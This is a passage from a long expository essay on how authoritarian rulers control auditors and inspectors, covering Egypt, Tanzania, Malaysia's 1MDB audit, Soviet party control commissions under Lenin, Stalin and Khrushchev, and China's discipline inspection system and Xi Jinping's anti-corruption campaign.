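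President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi appointed a committee to examine the claim, and in January 2016 it accused Geneina of misleading the public. Egypt's 2014 constitution promised independence to oversight bodies such as Geneina's, but a decree Sisi issued in July 2015 let the president dismiss their heads on broad grounds, including harm to national security. Sisi dismissed Geneina in March 2016. A court then sentenced him to a year in prison for spreading false news, though an appeal court suspended the sentence.

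Geneina's figure is disputed, so its accuracy is hard to judge. If it was wrong, Sisi could have answered him by publishing the audits behind it. Sisi removed him instead, which also warned the next auditor. In 2018 a military court sentenced Geneina to five years in prison over a different matter, after he said that Sami Anan, a former general who had tried to run against Sisi, had documents incriminating senior officials.

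### Tanzania: the legislature turned on the auditor

Under Tanzania's constitution, the Controller and Auditor General reports to the president, who must have the report laid before the National Assembly. If the president fails to do so, the auditor can send it directly to the Speaker.

Mussa Assad held the post from 2014. The opposition politician Zitto Kabwe used figures from Assad's report on the 2016/17 financial year to argue that the government could not account for 1.5 trillion shillings, more than $600 million. The government denied that any money was missing and blamed differences in accounting. Late in 2018, Assad told a United Nations radio interviewer that parliament's failure to act on his reports was a sign of weakness.

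The Speaker summoned Tanzania's auditor general to explain himself, and in April 2019 the National Assembly, which the ruling party dominated, resolved to stop working with him. President John Magufuli replaced him that November, when the auditor's first five-year term ended. He was 58, and critics argued that the constitution entitled him to stay until he was 60.

The reports of Mussa Assad, Tanzania's auditor general, reached the National Assembly, as INTOSAI recommends. But the president's party held the majority there, and the Assembly punished Assad for complaining that it had ignored his reports.

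### Malaysia: the missing paragraphs

Malaysia in 2016 was a borderline case of authoritarian rule. The same coalition had governed since independence under election rules that favoured it, but it could still lose, and did in 2018. The government had asked the auditor general to examine 1MDB, a state investment fund whose advisory board Prime Minister Najib Razak chaired. American prosecutors later alleged that people connected with the fund had stolen $4.5 billion.

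In February 2016, before parliament's Public Accounts Committee received the auditors' report on 1MDB, senior officials met the auditors and 1MDB's chief executive, Arul Kanda, to discuss changes to it. The final version no longer mentioned that 1MDB had two conflicting sets of accounts for 2014, or that Low Taek Jho, the financier whom prosecutors later accused of organising the theft from 1MDB, had attended a board meeting. The government then classified the report as an official secret.

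Officials had most copies of the earlier version destroyed, but an auditor named Nor Salwani Muhammad kept one. The copy was of little public use while Najib remained in power. After his coalition lost the May 2018 election, the new government declassified the report, and that November a new auditor general revealed the changes.

Prosecutors charged Najib with ordering the changes and Arul Kanda with helping him. A court acquitted both men in March 2023. By then Najib was in prison for crimes involving money from a former 1MDB subsidiary.

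## Who controls the inspectors: Soviet control commissions

The officials who altered the 1MDB audit had to change findings that auditors had already made. In the Soviet Union, both Stalin and the provincial leaders below him could intervene earlier, by choosing the control commissions' inspectors. Adams explains in *Public Control Systems in the USSR* that the Russian word for "control" is narrower than the English one and means checking. An inspector might check that a factory had met its plan without having any power to run it.

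### Lenin's plan of January 1923

By 1923 the Soviet state had two inspectorates: the Central Control Commission, which disciplined members of the Communist Party, and the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection, or Rabkrin, which examined government offices and the economy. Lenin was gravely ill, and Stalin had been the party's general secretary for nine months.

In *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*, Lenin (1923) proposed merging the state inspectorate, Rabkrin, with the party's Central Control Commission. The next party congress would elect 75 to 100 workers and peasants to the commission. They would have the same rights as members of the Central Committee, which governed the party between congresses, and the commission and the committee would meet together every two months. Rabkrin would shrink to 300 or 400 well-paid specialists, who would have to pass a test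 of their knowledge of government.

Some of the new members would attend every meeting of the Politburo, the small group that ran the party from day to day. They would normally receive its papers at least a day in advance. They were to ask questions, verify documents and let nobody's authority stop them, "neither that of the General Secretary" nor that of any other Central Committee member.

On paper, Lenin's plan came close to a check on the ruler, because the inspectors could examine the Politburo's business and did not owe their places to it. But Lenin did not say what would happen if they found something wrong. He gave them no power to suspend a Politburo decision, so they would have had to win over the joint meeting with the Central Committee.

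Lenin also wanted the inspectors to reduce the influence of personal quarrels on the Central Committee and so prevent a split in the party. This could conflict with their duty to check the party's leaders, because an inspector who challenged the general secretary might cause a split.

To keep its inspectors independent, the party already had a rule that nobody could sit on a control commission and a party committee at the same time (Getty 1997, *Pragmatists and Puritans*). The rule prevented a provincial party secretary from joining the local commission and judging complaints against himself, but it did not stop him from choosing the people who would judge them.

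### Stalin's allies take over the commission

Lenin died in January 1924. Daniłowski, in *The evolution of the state control system in Soviet Russia*, notes that Lenin had no chance to carry out much of what he wanted, and that Stalin, who ruled for almost 30 years, did so in his own way.

According to Getty, all the commission's leading figures in the 1920s were loyal to Stalin. The commission was officially neutral in political disputes, but it treated opposition within the party as a breach of discipline, which it had the authority to punish. This allowed the leadership to use it against Leon Trotsky and other critics.

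The joint meetings also helped Stalin. The commission and the Central Committee met together 13 times in the 1920s, and Stalin's supporters used the commission's votes to enlarge their majorities. If a Central Committee of 40 were divided 22 to 18, the minority would need to win over only three people to gain control. If 75 inspectors joined the vote and 70 of them supported the leadership, the split would become 92 to 23, and the minority would need to win over 35. Lenin had wanted a large commission so that it could stand up to the leaders, but its size made it more useful to Stalin once he controlled it.

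### Local leaders take over the rest

In the provinces, inspectors depended on the local party committees they inspected. Party organisations formally elected the members of their own control commissions, but in practice the committees chose them. By the late 1920s, Getty writes, the local commissions did little more than run errands for these committees.

Moscow tolerated this because it needed strong provincial leaders to force peasants onto collective farms and build industry. These men were far from the capital and communications were poor. They could speed up or stall a national campaign, and they used party purges to protect their friends and get rid of their opponents.

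The commissions still did a good deal of ordinary work. *Participation of the Control Commissions of the RCP (B)* describes how, in 1923 and 1924, teams of three party and state auditors checked whether officials were fit for their posts. In 1933 the control commission and Rabkrin in the Western Region, around Smolensk, handled more than 29,000 complaints from citizens. The commission investigated 8,000 of the complaints addressed to it, and 49 percent of the people investigated lost their party membership.

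The commissions also heard appeals from people whom party committees had expelled. Nationally, they reversed between half and three quarters of the expulsions they considered. In the Western Region, the regional commission readmitted 55 percent of all those expelled locally in 1931, and Moscow readmitted another 4 percent.

These inspectors were therefore willing to overrule some lower-level officials. A provincial leader had little to lose when they corrected a village party cell or punished a drunken farm chairman, and he may have been glad that they dealt with the complaints. The figures come from the commission's own reports and do not show how often it acted against the provincial leader or his friends.

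### A new commission under the Central Committee

At the 1934 party congress, Stalin complained that provincial leaders behaved like princes who thought Moscow's decisions were written for fools. He blamed nine tenths of the party's failures on the lack of a proper system for checking whether officials carried out decisions. The congress replaced the old commission and Rabkrin with a Soviet Control Commission for the state and a Party Control Commission.

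The Party Control Commission worked directly under the Central Committee, so it lacked even the formal independence of its predecessor. Getty argues that Stalin already controlled the inspectors before the change. Twelve of the 25 full members of the old commission's leading body moved to one of the new commissions, and six more joined the Central Committee. In Getty's view, Stalin made the change to take inspection away from provincial leaders.

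Moscow began appointing an inspector, called a plenipotentiary, for each region. The plenipotentiary did not answer to the local party secretary. China later made a similar change when it moved control of county courts to the provinces.

The new inspectors could attend any party meeting in the country and read the Politburo's minutes. They could give binding orders to factories, government offices and district party committees, but not to regional party committees. An inspector who disagreed with a regional first secretary had to take the matter to the Central Committee, whose members included many first secretaries.

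The provincial leaders found other ways to resist. A Ukrainian inspector who had criticised the regional committee at one of its meetings came back from holiday to find that the minutes recorded neither his speech nor his presence. In the Azov-Black Sea territory, the party committee delayed or forbade publication of the inspectors' decisions in the local press. After a few months, Lazar Kaganovich, the commission's head, sided partly with the provincial leaders, telling inspectors to keep party committees informed and not to publish results without their approval.

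### Paparde against Rumiantsev

Getty followed one of these conflicts through the archives of Smolensk. Ivan Rumiantsev, a former metalworker who sat on the Central Committee, had run the Western Region since 1929. Factories and a district were named after him. Moscow judged him by results such as the flax harvest and for years did not ask how he got them. He gave jobs to capable people even if their class background was suspect.

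Leonid Paparde, a decorated Civil War veteran and the son of a Latvian peasant, arrived as the Party Control Commission's plenipotentiary in 1935. He had written a pamphlet warning against "bourgeois sentimentality". Moscow judged him by how many people he investigated and expelled. He summoned district secretaries to his office at one in the morning and kept them until daybreak.

In 1935 the party ordered a check of every member's documents. Party committees carried out the check, and the inspectors monitored them. In June the Central Committee publicly condemned the Western Region for leaving the work to junior clerks, who had expelled large numbers of innocent people in batches. Getty thinks Paparde had probably supplied the evidence, because Paparde gave a speech two days later full of examples from around the region. Rumiantsev admitted to "gross political mistakes" but kept his job.

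The local inspector in Saratov also complained that the party was expelling too many people. When the first secretary, Krinitskii, ignored him, the inspector reported to Moscow, and the Central Committee sent one of its secretaries to support him. Krinitskii protested that the inspectors had become "a second center" of power in his region. In both regions the inspectors were objecting to reckless expulsions, although Getty calls them puritans and the secretaries pragmatists.

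Rumiantsev and Krinitskii could survive these attacks because Moscow still needed them. The regional leaders got their revenge in March 1936, when a meeting of the Party Control Commission, a year and a half overdue, passed resolutions that obliged plenipotentiaries to tell first secretaries regularly what they planned to investigate. The commission's regional panels needed the region's agreement before expelling or readmitting anyone. They could simply pass complaints about party leaders to the party organisation responsible.

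The press reported that these decisions came from Stalin personally. Nikolai Yezhov, who by then headed the commission, told inspectors that they would be held responsible if officials failed to carry out Moscow's orders. This gave inspectors a reason to hide failures, since reporting a missed target might incriminate them.

### The terror destroys both sides

The conflict resumed in the spring of 1937, after the Central Committee had criticised regional leaders for behaving like bureaucrats. Paparde accused Reznikov, an official on Rumiantsev's staff, and persuaded the local prosecutor to approve his arrest. Rumiantsev telephoned the secret police in Moscow, found that they had nothing against Reznikov, and refused to act. Paparde expelled Reznikov from the party anyway. Around the same time, Rumiantsev asked one of his district secretaries, "Who is your boss, Paparde or the obkom [regional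 committee]?"

Moscow also tried to weaken the regional leaders by ordering party elections with secret ballots and several candidates. Members voted out many district secretaries that May, but none of the more than 70 regional first secretaries lost his post.

Stalin then used force. In June 1937 Kaganovich came to Smolensk and supervised the arrest of Rumiantsev and nearly all the region's leaders. Paparde, who had been fighting Rumiantsev for two years, was the hero of the meeting and became acting second secretary. The following January the police arrested him too. The charge, that he had joined a conspiracy led by his former superior in Siberia, had little to do with his work as an inspector in Smolensk. He confessed to everything at a trial that lasted 15 minutes, and the secret police shot him on 29 August 1938.

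In *Intra-party control in the USSR as an element of the public administration system*, Yudin (2025) found that the secret police also shot the men who had led the commission's panels in Ivanovo and Yaroslavl. Before their own arrests, the commission's staff had helped draw up lists of suspects for the terror.

Getty interprets the terror as a sign of weakness. Stalin turned to mass arrests after inspectors, document checks and elections had failed to bring the regions under control. The new regional secretaries soon regained the authority held by the men Stalin had killed, and in 1939 they took over the work of the commission's regional panels. Getty also argues that Stalin could have killed his disobedient subordinates much earlier and with less risk, so he probably had not planned the killings in advance. This argument is less convincing, because Stalin might have delayed for other reasons,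 such as wanting to keep experienced men until the worst of collectivisation was over.

Yudin advises caution about Getty's work, which he thinks treats Stalin's reforms of the 1930s as genuinely democratic. He also thinks that fewer meetings and less publicity do not prove the commission declined, because the Central Committee hardly met during the Second World War either. This weakens Getty's evidence about meetings and publicity, but not the evidence that the inspectors formally lost powers. Yudin himself reports that Moscow withdrew almost all its regional inspectors in the summer of 1939, though it sent new ones a year later.

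### Several small inspectorates

Soviet factories faced more than one set of inspectors. *Hierarchies and Markets*, by Harrison and Markevich, describes how planning, arbitration, audit and state security agencies all regulated the defence industry, with overlapping duties. The inspectorates also watched other enforcers, including judges. In one region the Party Control Commission dismissed 70 of the 120.

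In *How Much Control is Enough?*, Markevich (2007) argues that Stalin accepted this duplication because he had to allow for disloyal inspectors. Party officials who worked with a factory's managers every day might begin to cover up for them, so Stalin wanted somebody else to check both groups. The collusion model also supports using separate inspectors.

More inspectorates could also create what Markevich calls a "chaos of orders". Suppose one inspector tells a factory to ship its tractors at once and another tells it to hold them back for repairs. The director cannot obey both, and he can blame whichever inspector he disobeys for the result. The problem was particularly serious in the Soviet Union because inspectors had the right to intervene as well as report. Krinitskii's complaint about a second centre of power was self-interested but described a real difficulty.

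Stalin limited the size of the inspectorates several times and encouraged people to inform on their superiors, which cost less. The Party Control Commission had 97 central staff in 1934, no more than 20 during the war and 41 in 1951. In 1946 the Ministry of State Control, then the state's main inspectorate, asked to conduct criminal investigations and send cases straight to court, but Stalin refused.

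The commission had too few people to deal with everything it learned. Between July 1940 and February 1941, its governing bureau received 789 reports from regional inspectors and made decisions on 83 of them.

### Punish the manager or help him?

When an inspector reported that a factory had missed its target, Stalin often could not tell whether the manager had been lazy or the target had been impossible. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Markevich analyses this problem as a game between a dictator and a manager.

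Suppose a dictator sends one order to each of 100 factories, and each order carried out is worth 100 to him. Twenty of the orders are impossible to fulfil because they contain a mistake, such as allocating too little steel. Each manager knows whether his own order is possible, but the dictator does not. If an order fails, the dictator can punish the manager at a cost of 50, send extra resources at a cost of 60, do both, or give up.

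Punishment alone gets the order carried out only if the order was possible in the first place. Adding resources without punishment achieves nothing, because an unpunished manager keeps shirking. Doing both always works but costs 110, more than the order is worth. The dictator therefore has to choose between punishing the manager and giving up on the order.

If he punished every failure, no manager whose order could be carried out would dare to shirk. Every failure would then come from an impossible order, and punishing it would be a waste. If he never punished anybody, every manager would shirk.

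The equilibrium lies between these extremes. Of the 80 managers with possible orders, 20 shirk, so 40 orders fail and half of the failures are the manager's fault. Punishment then has an even chance of rescuing an order worth 100, so its expected gain of 50 equals its cost. If a manager gains 20 by shirking, after subtracting the bonus he gives up, and loses 40 when punished, the dictator has to punish half of those who fail to keep the other managers working. He punishes 20 managers, of whom on average ten had impossible orders.

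The dictator does better with orders that matter more to him. If each order were worth 200 to him, he would punish and help every time. For less important orders, he can sometimes combine help with a threat, which loses him less than real punishment would. The threat is believable because once the steel has arrived, the manager can no longer blame a shortage.

Markevich compared these predictions with 507 economic cases that the Party Control Commission's bureau decided in six sample years. The commission could help managers, who sometimes asked it to intervene with their suppliers. It once proposed transferring 200 tons of sulphur to a chemical plant.

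The three kinds of decision the model predicts made up about 81 percent of the total: help with a threat (34.9 percent), punishment without help (27.8 percent) and punishment with help (18.2 percent). Almost 15 percent of decisions were threats without help, which a dictator should never use according to the model. The bureau also punished and helped slightly more often in the defence industry, which Stalin valued most, by 23.5 percent to 18.6 percent. Markevich reports this difference as statistically significant, but with only 85 defence cases, chance could easily produce it.

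The bureau's decisions changed a great deal over time.

| Year | Economic cases | Punished | Threatened only | Given help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 164 | 67% | 27% | 60% |
| 1937 | 41 | 66% | 27% | 71% |
| 1940 | 127 | 9% | 88% | 78% |
| 1944 | 84 | 8% | 81% | 60% |
| 1948 | 37 | 89% | 11% | 3% |
| 1951 | 54 | 81% | 19% | 28% |

(Some managers received help as well as a punishment or threat.)

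Markevich thinks the terror of 1937 and 1938 made managers so afraid that threats were enough. During the war Stalin needed his managers too much to punish them, and afterwards he had to rebuild his reputation for severity.

The mix of cases explains part of the later change. Theft and fraud made up two thirds of the cases in 1948, and the commission could not resolve those by sending extra steel. Theft and fraud cannot explain the fall in punishment between 1937 and 1940, because there were hardly any such cases in either year. But the commission also lost much of its standing in that period, as Markevich acknowledges, and it may have threatened people because it could do little else.

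The commission could punish officials, but it left cases that personally involved the most powerful ones for Stalin and the Central Committee to decide. In 1948 it investigated Polina Zhemchuzhina, the wife of Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov, but Stalin and the Politburo made the final decision.

### Managers who could not obey every rule

In Markevich's game, a manager can carry out a feasible order simply by working hard. According to Belova's *Economic Crime and Punishment*, hard work was not enough for Soviet managers. The study uses the Party Control Commission's archives from 1934 to 1939, which cover more than 3,000 investigations of economic officials, to show how an honest factory director would end up breaking the law.

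The director's official suppliers fail to deliver the materials he needs. He asks the ministry for help, and it tells him to make do with less. He cannot legally buy materials elsewhere, so he sends agents to persuade his suppliers. The agents are illegal and are not in his staffing plan, so he has to disguise their wages in the accounts. One supply agency in Rostov offered its agents 400 roubles, plus a bonus for each carload of metal they obtained.

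The supplier wants more than the official price, or wants some of the factory's products in exchange. To raise the money, the director overcharges his own customers or sells goods allocated to someone else under the plan. He also needs cash for bonuses and for presents to local officials, so he sends the state bank a false invoice. He has now broken the law at least five times to meet the plan, and missing it would also have been an offence.

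When two factories made a forbidden exchange, both gained, so neither complained. But the commission could find violations in almost any factory it inspected, which gave inspectors a great deal of discretion over whom to punish.

The control commissions punished managers unevenly. The director of a glassworks that traded window glass for fish and dairy products to feed its workers lost his party membership and went to court. A tyre factory in Yaroslavl that traded tyres for sweets got off lightly because it had met its plan. Another factory's director had reported less than half of its real capacity to get an easy target. He received only the mildest punishment, partly because he then exceeded that target by 50 percent.

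Powerful friends also seem to have helped party members get their punishments reduced. The party expelled Gassan-Ali-Omed, who ran a cheese factory, in April 1933, but readmitted him a few months later after the food minister, Anastas Mikoyan, reduced the punishment to a reprimand. In September 1934 the commission expelled him again after an audit found losses and embezzlement of more than three million roubles. Two months later it reduced this punishment to a reprimand too. Belova sees no plausible explanation except that he had protectors, though the files do not prove it.

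Reprimands lost their force as they piled up. One collective farm director had received 18. Belova points out that if the commission had applied the law strictly, it would have had to dismiss and jail virtually every manager in the country. It could not do that and keep the factories running. With violations so common, Stalin could learn little from them about whether a manager was stealing or just doing his job well.

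### Shelepin and the Party-State Control Committee

Nikita Khrushchev, who led the party after Stalin's death in 1953, revived Lenin's idea of a single inspectorate. In November 1962 he combined party and state inspection in a Party-State Control Committee. According to *Institutional Change in the 1970s*, its model was the merged body of 1923. Khrushchev also brought back the volunteer inspectors whom Stalin had gradually excluded, according to Adams.

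Aleksandr Shelepin, a former chief of the KGB, the security police, headed the committee. On 14 October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev from office, and historians generally count Shelepin among the organisers of the plot. Archontology's *Presidium of the Central Committee* records that he became a full member of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, on 16 November. According to a CIA study, Shelepin and another party secretary, Nikolai Podgorny, seemed to have more real power than the new party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in the first months after Khrushchev's fall.

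The committee itself may have contributed little to Khrushchev's fall, although this looks like a case in which an inspectorate helped to bring down a ruler. Shelepin was also a secretary of the Central Committee, and his ally Vladimir Semichastny ran the KGB. The plotters needed enough votes in the Central Committee and the support of the KGB, not an inspector's finding against Khrushchev.

The committee still gave Shelepin authority over inspectors in both the party and the state, which gave Brezhnev good reason to worry. In December 1965 the leadership replaced it with a People's Control Committee. The Spectator's *After the Reshuffle* noted at the time that Brezhnev had shown little enthusiasm for the old committee and had not praised Shelepin's work there. It suggested the change might be a step towards liberalisation, but the CIA study describes Brezhnev using indirect methods to neutralise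 Shelepin, and breaking up his inspectorate would fit that pattern.

The new committee recruited huge numbers of volunteers. Adams, who studied it in 1970, concluded that it mattered mainly for teaching Soviet citizens to accept the party's rules as their own.

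## Who gets investigated: party discipline inspection in China

The Chinese Communist Party modeled its discipline system on the Soviet one and inherited its weakness of letting local leaders control the inspectors who were supposed to watch them. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection heads the system and has branches in every province, city and county. It can punish only party members, but Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China’s Anti-Corruption Campaign*, note that almost all officials at the rank of provincial governor or above belong to the party. At virtually every level, the head of government also ranks below the local party secretary.

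### Whom the commissions answer to

The party congress elects the central commission every five years, and the party's constitution places the commission under the Central Committee. Chinese inspectors attend the committee's meetings without a vote, unlike Soviet inspectors in the 1920s. They did so in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). At that meeting, Xi Jinping explained a draft resolution on party discipline, which the committee adopted.

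Below the centre, the commissions work under dual leadership, as auditors do, but their local superior is the party committee rather than the mayor. For decades the party committee had more control over them, because it chose their leaders and decided those leaders' next jobs.

In November 2013, the Central Committee gave higher discipline commissions more control over lower ones, in the same decision that moved county courts towards provincial management. Higher commissions took the lead in nominating the heads of lower ones. A commission that handles a serious accusation must now inform the commission above it as well as its own party committee. This makes it harder for a city party secretary to suppress an accusation. But the city still pays its inspectors, and they still need the secretary's permission to open a case.

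The party also sends inspection teams from outside. A central team typically spends a month or two in a province, ministry or state company, where it interviews officials, reads files and takes complaints from the public. It passes its evidence to the discipline commission and does not decide cases itself. The party had used such teams for about ten years before Xi took power. From 2013 it chose a team's leader separately for each round of visits, so officials could not know in advance whom to befriend.

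### From a tip to a trial

Suppose somebody writes to a provincial commission alleging that a city's mayor takes bribes from builders. The staff can set the letter aside, ask the mayor for an explanation, or quietly check his bank accounts and property. If they find enough evidence, the head of the commission asks the provincial party secretary for permission to open a formal case.

The person who must give permission depends on the suspect's rank.

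| Suspect | Who investigates | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau chief in a county government | County commission | County party secretary |
| Bureau chief in a city government | City commission | City party secretary |
| Mayor of an ordinary city | Provincial commission | Provincial party secretary |
| Deputy governor or minister | Central commission | Central party leadership |
| Member of the Central Military Commission | The military's own discipline commission | Central party leadership and the Central Military Commission |

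A commission that suspects one of the top party leaders at its own level must pass the case to the commission above. A city's inspectors therefore do not have to investigate the city party secretary, who could block their careers. The central commission, however, has no commission above it. On paper, the Central Committee could expel the general secretary by a two-thirds vote, but the central commission would first need the leadership he heads to approve an inquiry.

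Once the provincial secretary agrees, investigators can detain the mayor. Until 2018 they used a party procedure called *shuanggui*, which ordered a suspect to appear at an appointed time and place. Lorentzen and Lu describe how the suspect then disappeared, with no contact with colleagues, lawyers or family. A 2018 law replaced this with a form of detention called *liuzhi*, which has a legal time limit but still gives the detainee no right to a lawyer. The limit was six months until June 2025, when it rose to eight months for the most serious cases. Since then, investigators can also restart the detention period once if they discover a different major crime.

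The party usually expels an official before handing him over for prosecution. In July 2014, it announced an inquiry into Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen China's police and courts as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group. It expelled him that December, and a court sentenced him to life in prison the following June.

Lorentzen and Lu found no announced investigation that ended in dropped charges or exoneration. This may be because investigators wait until they are sure of a suspect's guilt before they detain anyone. But if nobody is ever cleared, a suspect's fate depends mainly on whether a party leader lets the case begin.

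### One staff with two names

Before 2018, several bodies shared anti-corruption work. The party commission could not punish a hospital director who had never joined the party, and the Ministry of Supervision covered only the executive branch. Prosecutors ran their own anti-corruption bureau. In March 2018, China's legislature created the National Supervisory Commission, which covers everyone who exercises public power, including judges, village heads and managers of state companies.

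Carothers, a political scientist, writes that the new commission absorbed the ministry, a corruption prevention bureau and the prosecutors' bureau. It shares an office and staff with the party's central commission, an arrangement known as "one team with two names". The same investigator can therefore punish a party member for breaking party rules and detain him under state law.

The party argues that unified leadership closes gaps between agencies and gives investigators enough authority to confront powerful people. The history of the Soviet commissions partly supports this, since regional inspectors lost disputes with party secretaries whenever Moscow sided with the secretaries. An agency outside the party, like Hong Kong's, would have to find its own protection against a provincial leader. The party also says that its discipline, which is stricter than the law, lets it correct officials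 before they commit crimes.

This argument is strongest for cases against local officials. A provincial investigator with Beijing's support can resist a city party secretary, but nobody could give him similar support against Beijing.

### A purge of rivals or a fight against corruption?

Xi began his anti-corruption campaign soon after he became party leader in November 2012. FPRI's *Xi Jinping's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2018) argues that its basic purpose, like that of Mao's campaigns, is to rid the party of opposition and potential rivals. *Xi Jinping’s Tiger Hunt*, a 2017 article that compares the campaign with Soviet purges, concludes that only a small part of it may be an attack on rivals. Wilson Center's *The Mixed Rationales and Mixed Results of Xi Jinping’s Anticorruption Campaign* argues that Xi is pursuing both goals.

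To find out how the party chooses its targets, researchers have to compare the officials it investigated with similar officials it left alone. Proof that the accused were corrupt would not be enough. Suppose 100 officials take bribes, and 20 of them are friends of the ruler. If the party jails eight of the other 80 and none of the 20, it has jailed only guilty people, but it has also shown that the ruler's friendship offers protection.

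Lorentzen and Lu collected more than 1,000 names that the central commission published between November 2012 and September 2015. Chinese journalists can write much more freely about a senior official once he has fallen, so press reports and legal documents revealed many of the links between the accused. The largest connected group had 162 people. Its most important members were Zhou Yongkang; Ling Jihua, a former close adviser to Xi's predecessor; and Su Rong, the party secretary of Jiangxi province.

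Bo Xilai ranked only 49th in this network, although he was widely seen as the only person of Xi's generation who might have competed with Xi for the leadership. Lorentzen and Lu thought a purge of rivals would have removed many more of Bo's associates. But Bo had lost his post in March 2012, eight months before their data begin, so Xi may not have needed to pursue Bo's supporters.

In 2012 the World Bank asked 2,700 private companies in 23 cities what obstacles they faced. Cities where companies complained more about courts, permits and corruption tended to have more officials indicted later in the campaign, though 23 cities are too few for a precise estimate.

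Lorentzen and Lu also studied how city leaders won promotion between 2006 and 2012. In most provinces, leaders whose cities grew faster were more likely to be promoted. In Sichuan, Shanxi and Jiangxi, where Zhou, Ling and Su had the most influence, faster growth did not help. City leaders there were more likely to be promoted if more of the officials around them later faced corruption charges.

The party later investigated many of the people whose promotions looked suspicious. Among city leaders with slow growth and no experience in the provincial party's general office, those who had been promoted were about 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to be indicted than those who had not. Among other city leaders, promotion made little difference. This supports the party's claim that it was punishing people who bought their jobs or joined in their superiors' corruption. It would also fit a campaign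 against the clients of three fallen leaders, since many of those clients had risen through the leaders' favour.

### Nobody with ties to Xi

Lorentzen and Lu tested the role of personal ties using the 322 people who sat on provincial party standing committees in 2012. They counted someone as potentially tied to Xi if the two came from the same province, had attended the same university or had worked in the same place at the same time.

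| | Indicted by autumn 2015 | Not indicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential tie to Xi | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| No such tie | 27 | 254 | 281 |

If ties to Xi had made no difference, three or four of the 41 would probably have fallen. A gap this large between the groups would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100.

The result has several possible explanations. Xi may have protected these officials, or investigators may have avoided them without being told to. He may also have worked with unusually honest people, though Lorentzen and Lu doubt this because of press reports about his family's wealth. The table also does not adjust for rank or region. Officials who had worked in central government were less likely to fall in any case, so if many of the 41 had worked there, that could explain part of the gap.

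Ties to the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee gave no clear protection from investigation. Lorentzen and Lu conclude that only Xi could or would shield his associates. But the estimate for the other six points slightly towards protection and is very imprecise, so those members may have protected some people without the test detecting it.

### Cheap land for leaders' relatives

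Researchers can use land sales to measure corruption without relying on the party's accusations. Local governments are the only sellers of land-use rights in China and record each sale on a public website. Chen and Kung (2019), in *Busting the “Princelings”*, analysed more than a million sales from 2004 to 2016 and identified companies linked to Politburo members. These companies paid 55.4 to 59.9 percent less than others. Provincial party secretaries who gave them discounts were 23.4 percent more likely to rise to national leadership.

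The data had serious errors. Manso (2025), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, found that nearly a third of the rows duplicated others, including over half of the rows for politically connected companies. Some of these rows recorded separate plots of the same size and price, but many recorded a single sale several times. Manso removed all the duplicates and repeated the analysis.

The discounts survived this correction. The figures below compare plots within 500 metres of one another, and follow from Manso's corrected estimates.

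| | Average discount before or without the change | Average discount after it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Xi's campaign | 60% | 46% |
| Visit to the province by a central inspection team | 56% | 14% |
| Arrival of a provincial party secretary appointed by Xi | 59% | 27% |

For land that would normally sell for 1,000 yuan per square metre, a company with Politburo connections paid about 440 yuan in a province that had not received a central inspection and about 860 yuan in one that had.

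Inspections from before 2012 had no detectable effect on the discounts, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that of the later inspections. So having inspection teams had not been enough to stop local officials from selling land cheaply to leaders' relatives. Xi's support may have made the difference, or the new teams may have been better at finding evidence. Either explanation would mean the results depended on what the leadership wanted from the teams.

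The evidence on how much land these companies bought is weaker. Chen and Kung reported a fall after 2012, but it disappeared when Manso removed the duplicates. The companies' advantage had also already started to shrink in 2011. Purchases still fell in provinces with central inspections or new party secretaries. Manso could not recheck the finding on promotions because the published data did not link sales to individual officials.

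Chen and Zhong (2017), in *The Economic Impact of China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, also found evidence that inspection visits changed behaviour. They used difference-in-differences to compare counties month by month as teams arrived at different times. Land sold by local governments became 3.9 percent more expensive after a visit. New businesses registered 0.9 percent less capital, mostly in sectors prone to corruption, such as construction.

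These studies support the view that the campaign reduced corruption, even corruption that benefited top leaders' families, but they do not show that the party punished those families. Local officials may have raised prices because they feared for themselves, while the buyers kept the land they had already bought cheaply. The Wilson Center essay observes that Xi has taken a hands-off approach to established elites.

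### Other ways to protect an ally

Political competition already seemed to affect who faced investigation before Xi's campaign had gone far. In *Weapons of the Powerful*, Zhu and Zhang (2016) studied provincial leadership changes and found that rivalry between incumbents and their predecessors' networks could raise the number of senior officials under investigation by up to 20 percent.

A ruler can also protect an ally after an investigation has started. *The Factional Logic of Political Protection in Authoritarian Regimes* (Trinh 2025) compares party investigations in China and Vietnam. In China, officials in provinces connected to the leader's faction received later and milder punishments, while in Vietnam such officials tended to escape investigation.

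Trinh attributes the contrast to how easily officials can change sides. In Vietnam they can credibly threaten to join another faction, so the leader has to offer them full protection. Chinese factions are more rigid, so the leader can offer less protection. One advantage for the leader may be that a lightly punished official knows the party has a file on him.

This appears to conflict with the finding that none of Xi's 41 potential associates fell. But Lorentzen and Lu studied a small group of provincial leaders during the campaign's first three years, while Trinh studied how protection varied across provinces. The most valuable allies might escape investigation while less valuable ones get milder penalties. A count of investigations alone would not show those milder penalties.

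Ties to local officials raised a company's risk of investigation, and ties to the central elite lowered it. This finding comes from a 2022 study of 408 companies under investigation, by Griffin and colleagues, which Kalyanpur describes in a summary of research on the campaign.

Xi, Yao and Zhang (2025), in *Purifying the Leviathan*, agree with Dauzat that corruption holds the ruling group together, but argue that it also erodes public support for the regime and eventually its officials' loyalty. In their account, leaders switch from tolerating corruption to punishing it when this danger becomes serious enough, so a campaign can be a real attack on corruption and also help the ruler stay in power.

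Officials subject to the campaign may be unable to judge its motive. *Decline of Factions* calls it a "broad purge" and argues that officials below the top cannot reliably tell whether factional ties, public anger or actual corruption will bring them down. That uncertainty could make them more honest, but also afraid to make decisions. Lorentzen and Lu mention reports of officials who stopped helping businesses for fear of looking corrupt.

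### Who inspects the inspectors?

Because discipline inspectors can end an official's career, they can also take bribes to keep quiet about what they find. In 2014 the central commission set up an office to investigate discipline staff, and that May it announced an inquiry into Wei Jian, the head of one of its own investigation departments. The party punished about 7,900 discipline officials nationwide between Xi's rise to power and the start of 2017, and more than 7,800 in 2023 alone, during a campaign to clean up the inspectorate. The increase could mean more corruption among inspectors or a more determined search for it.

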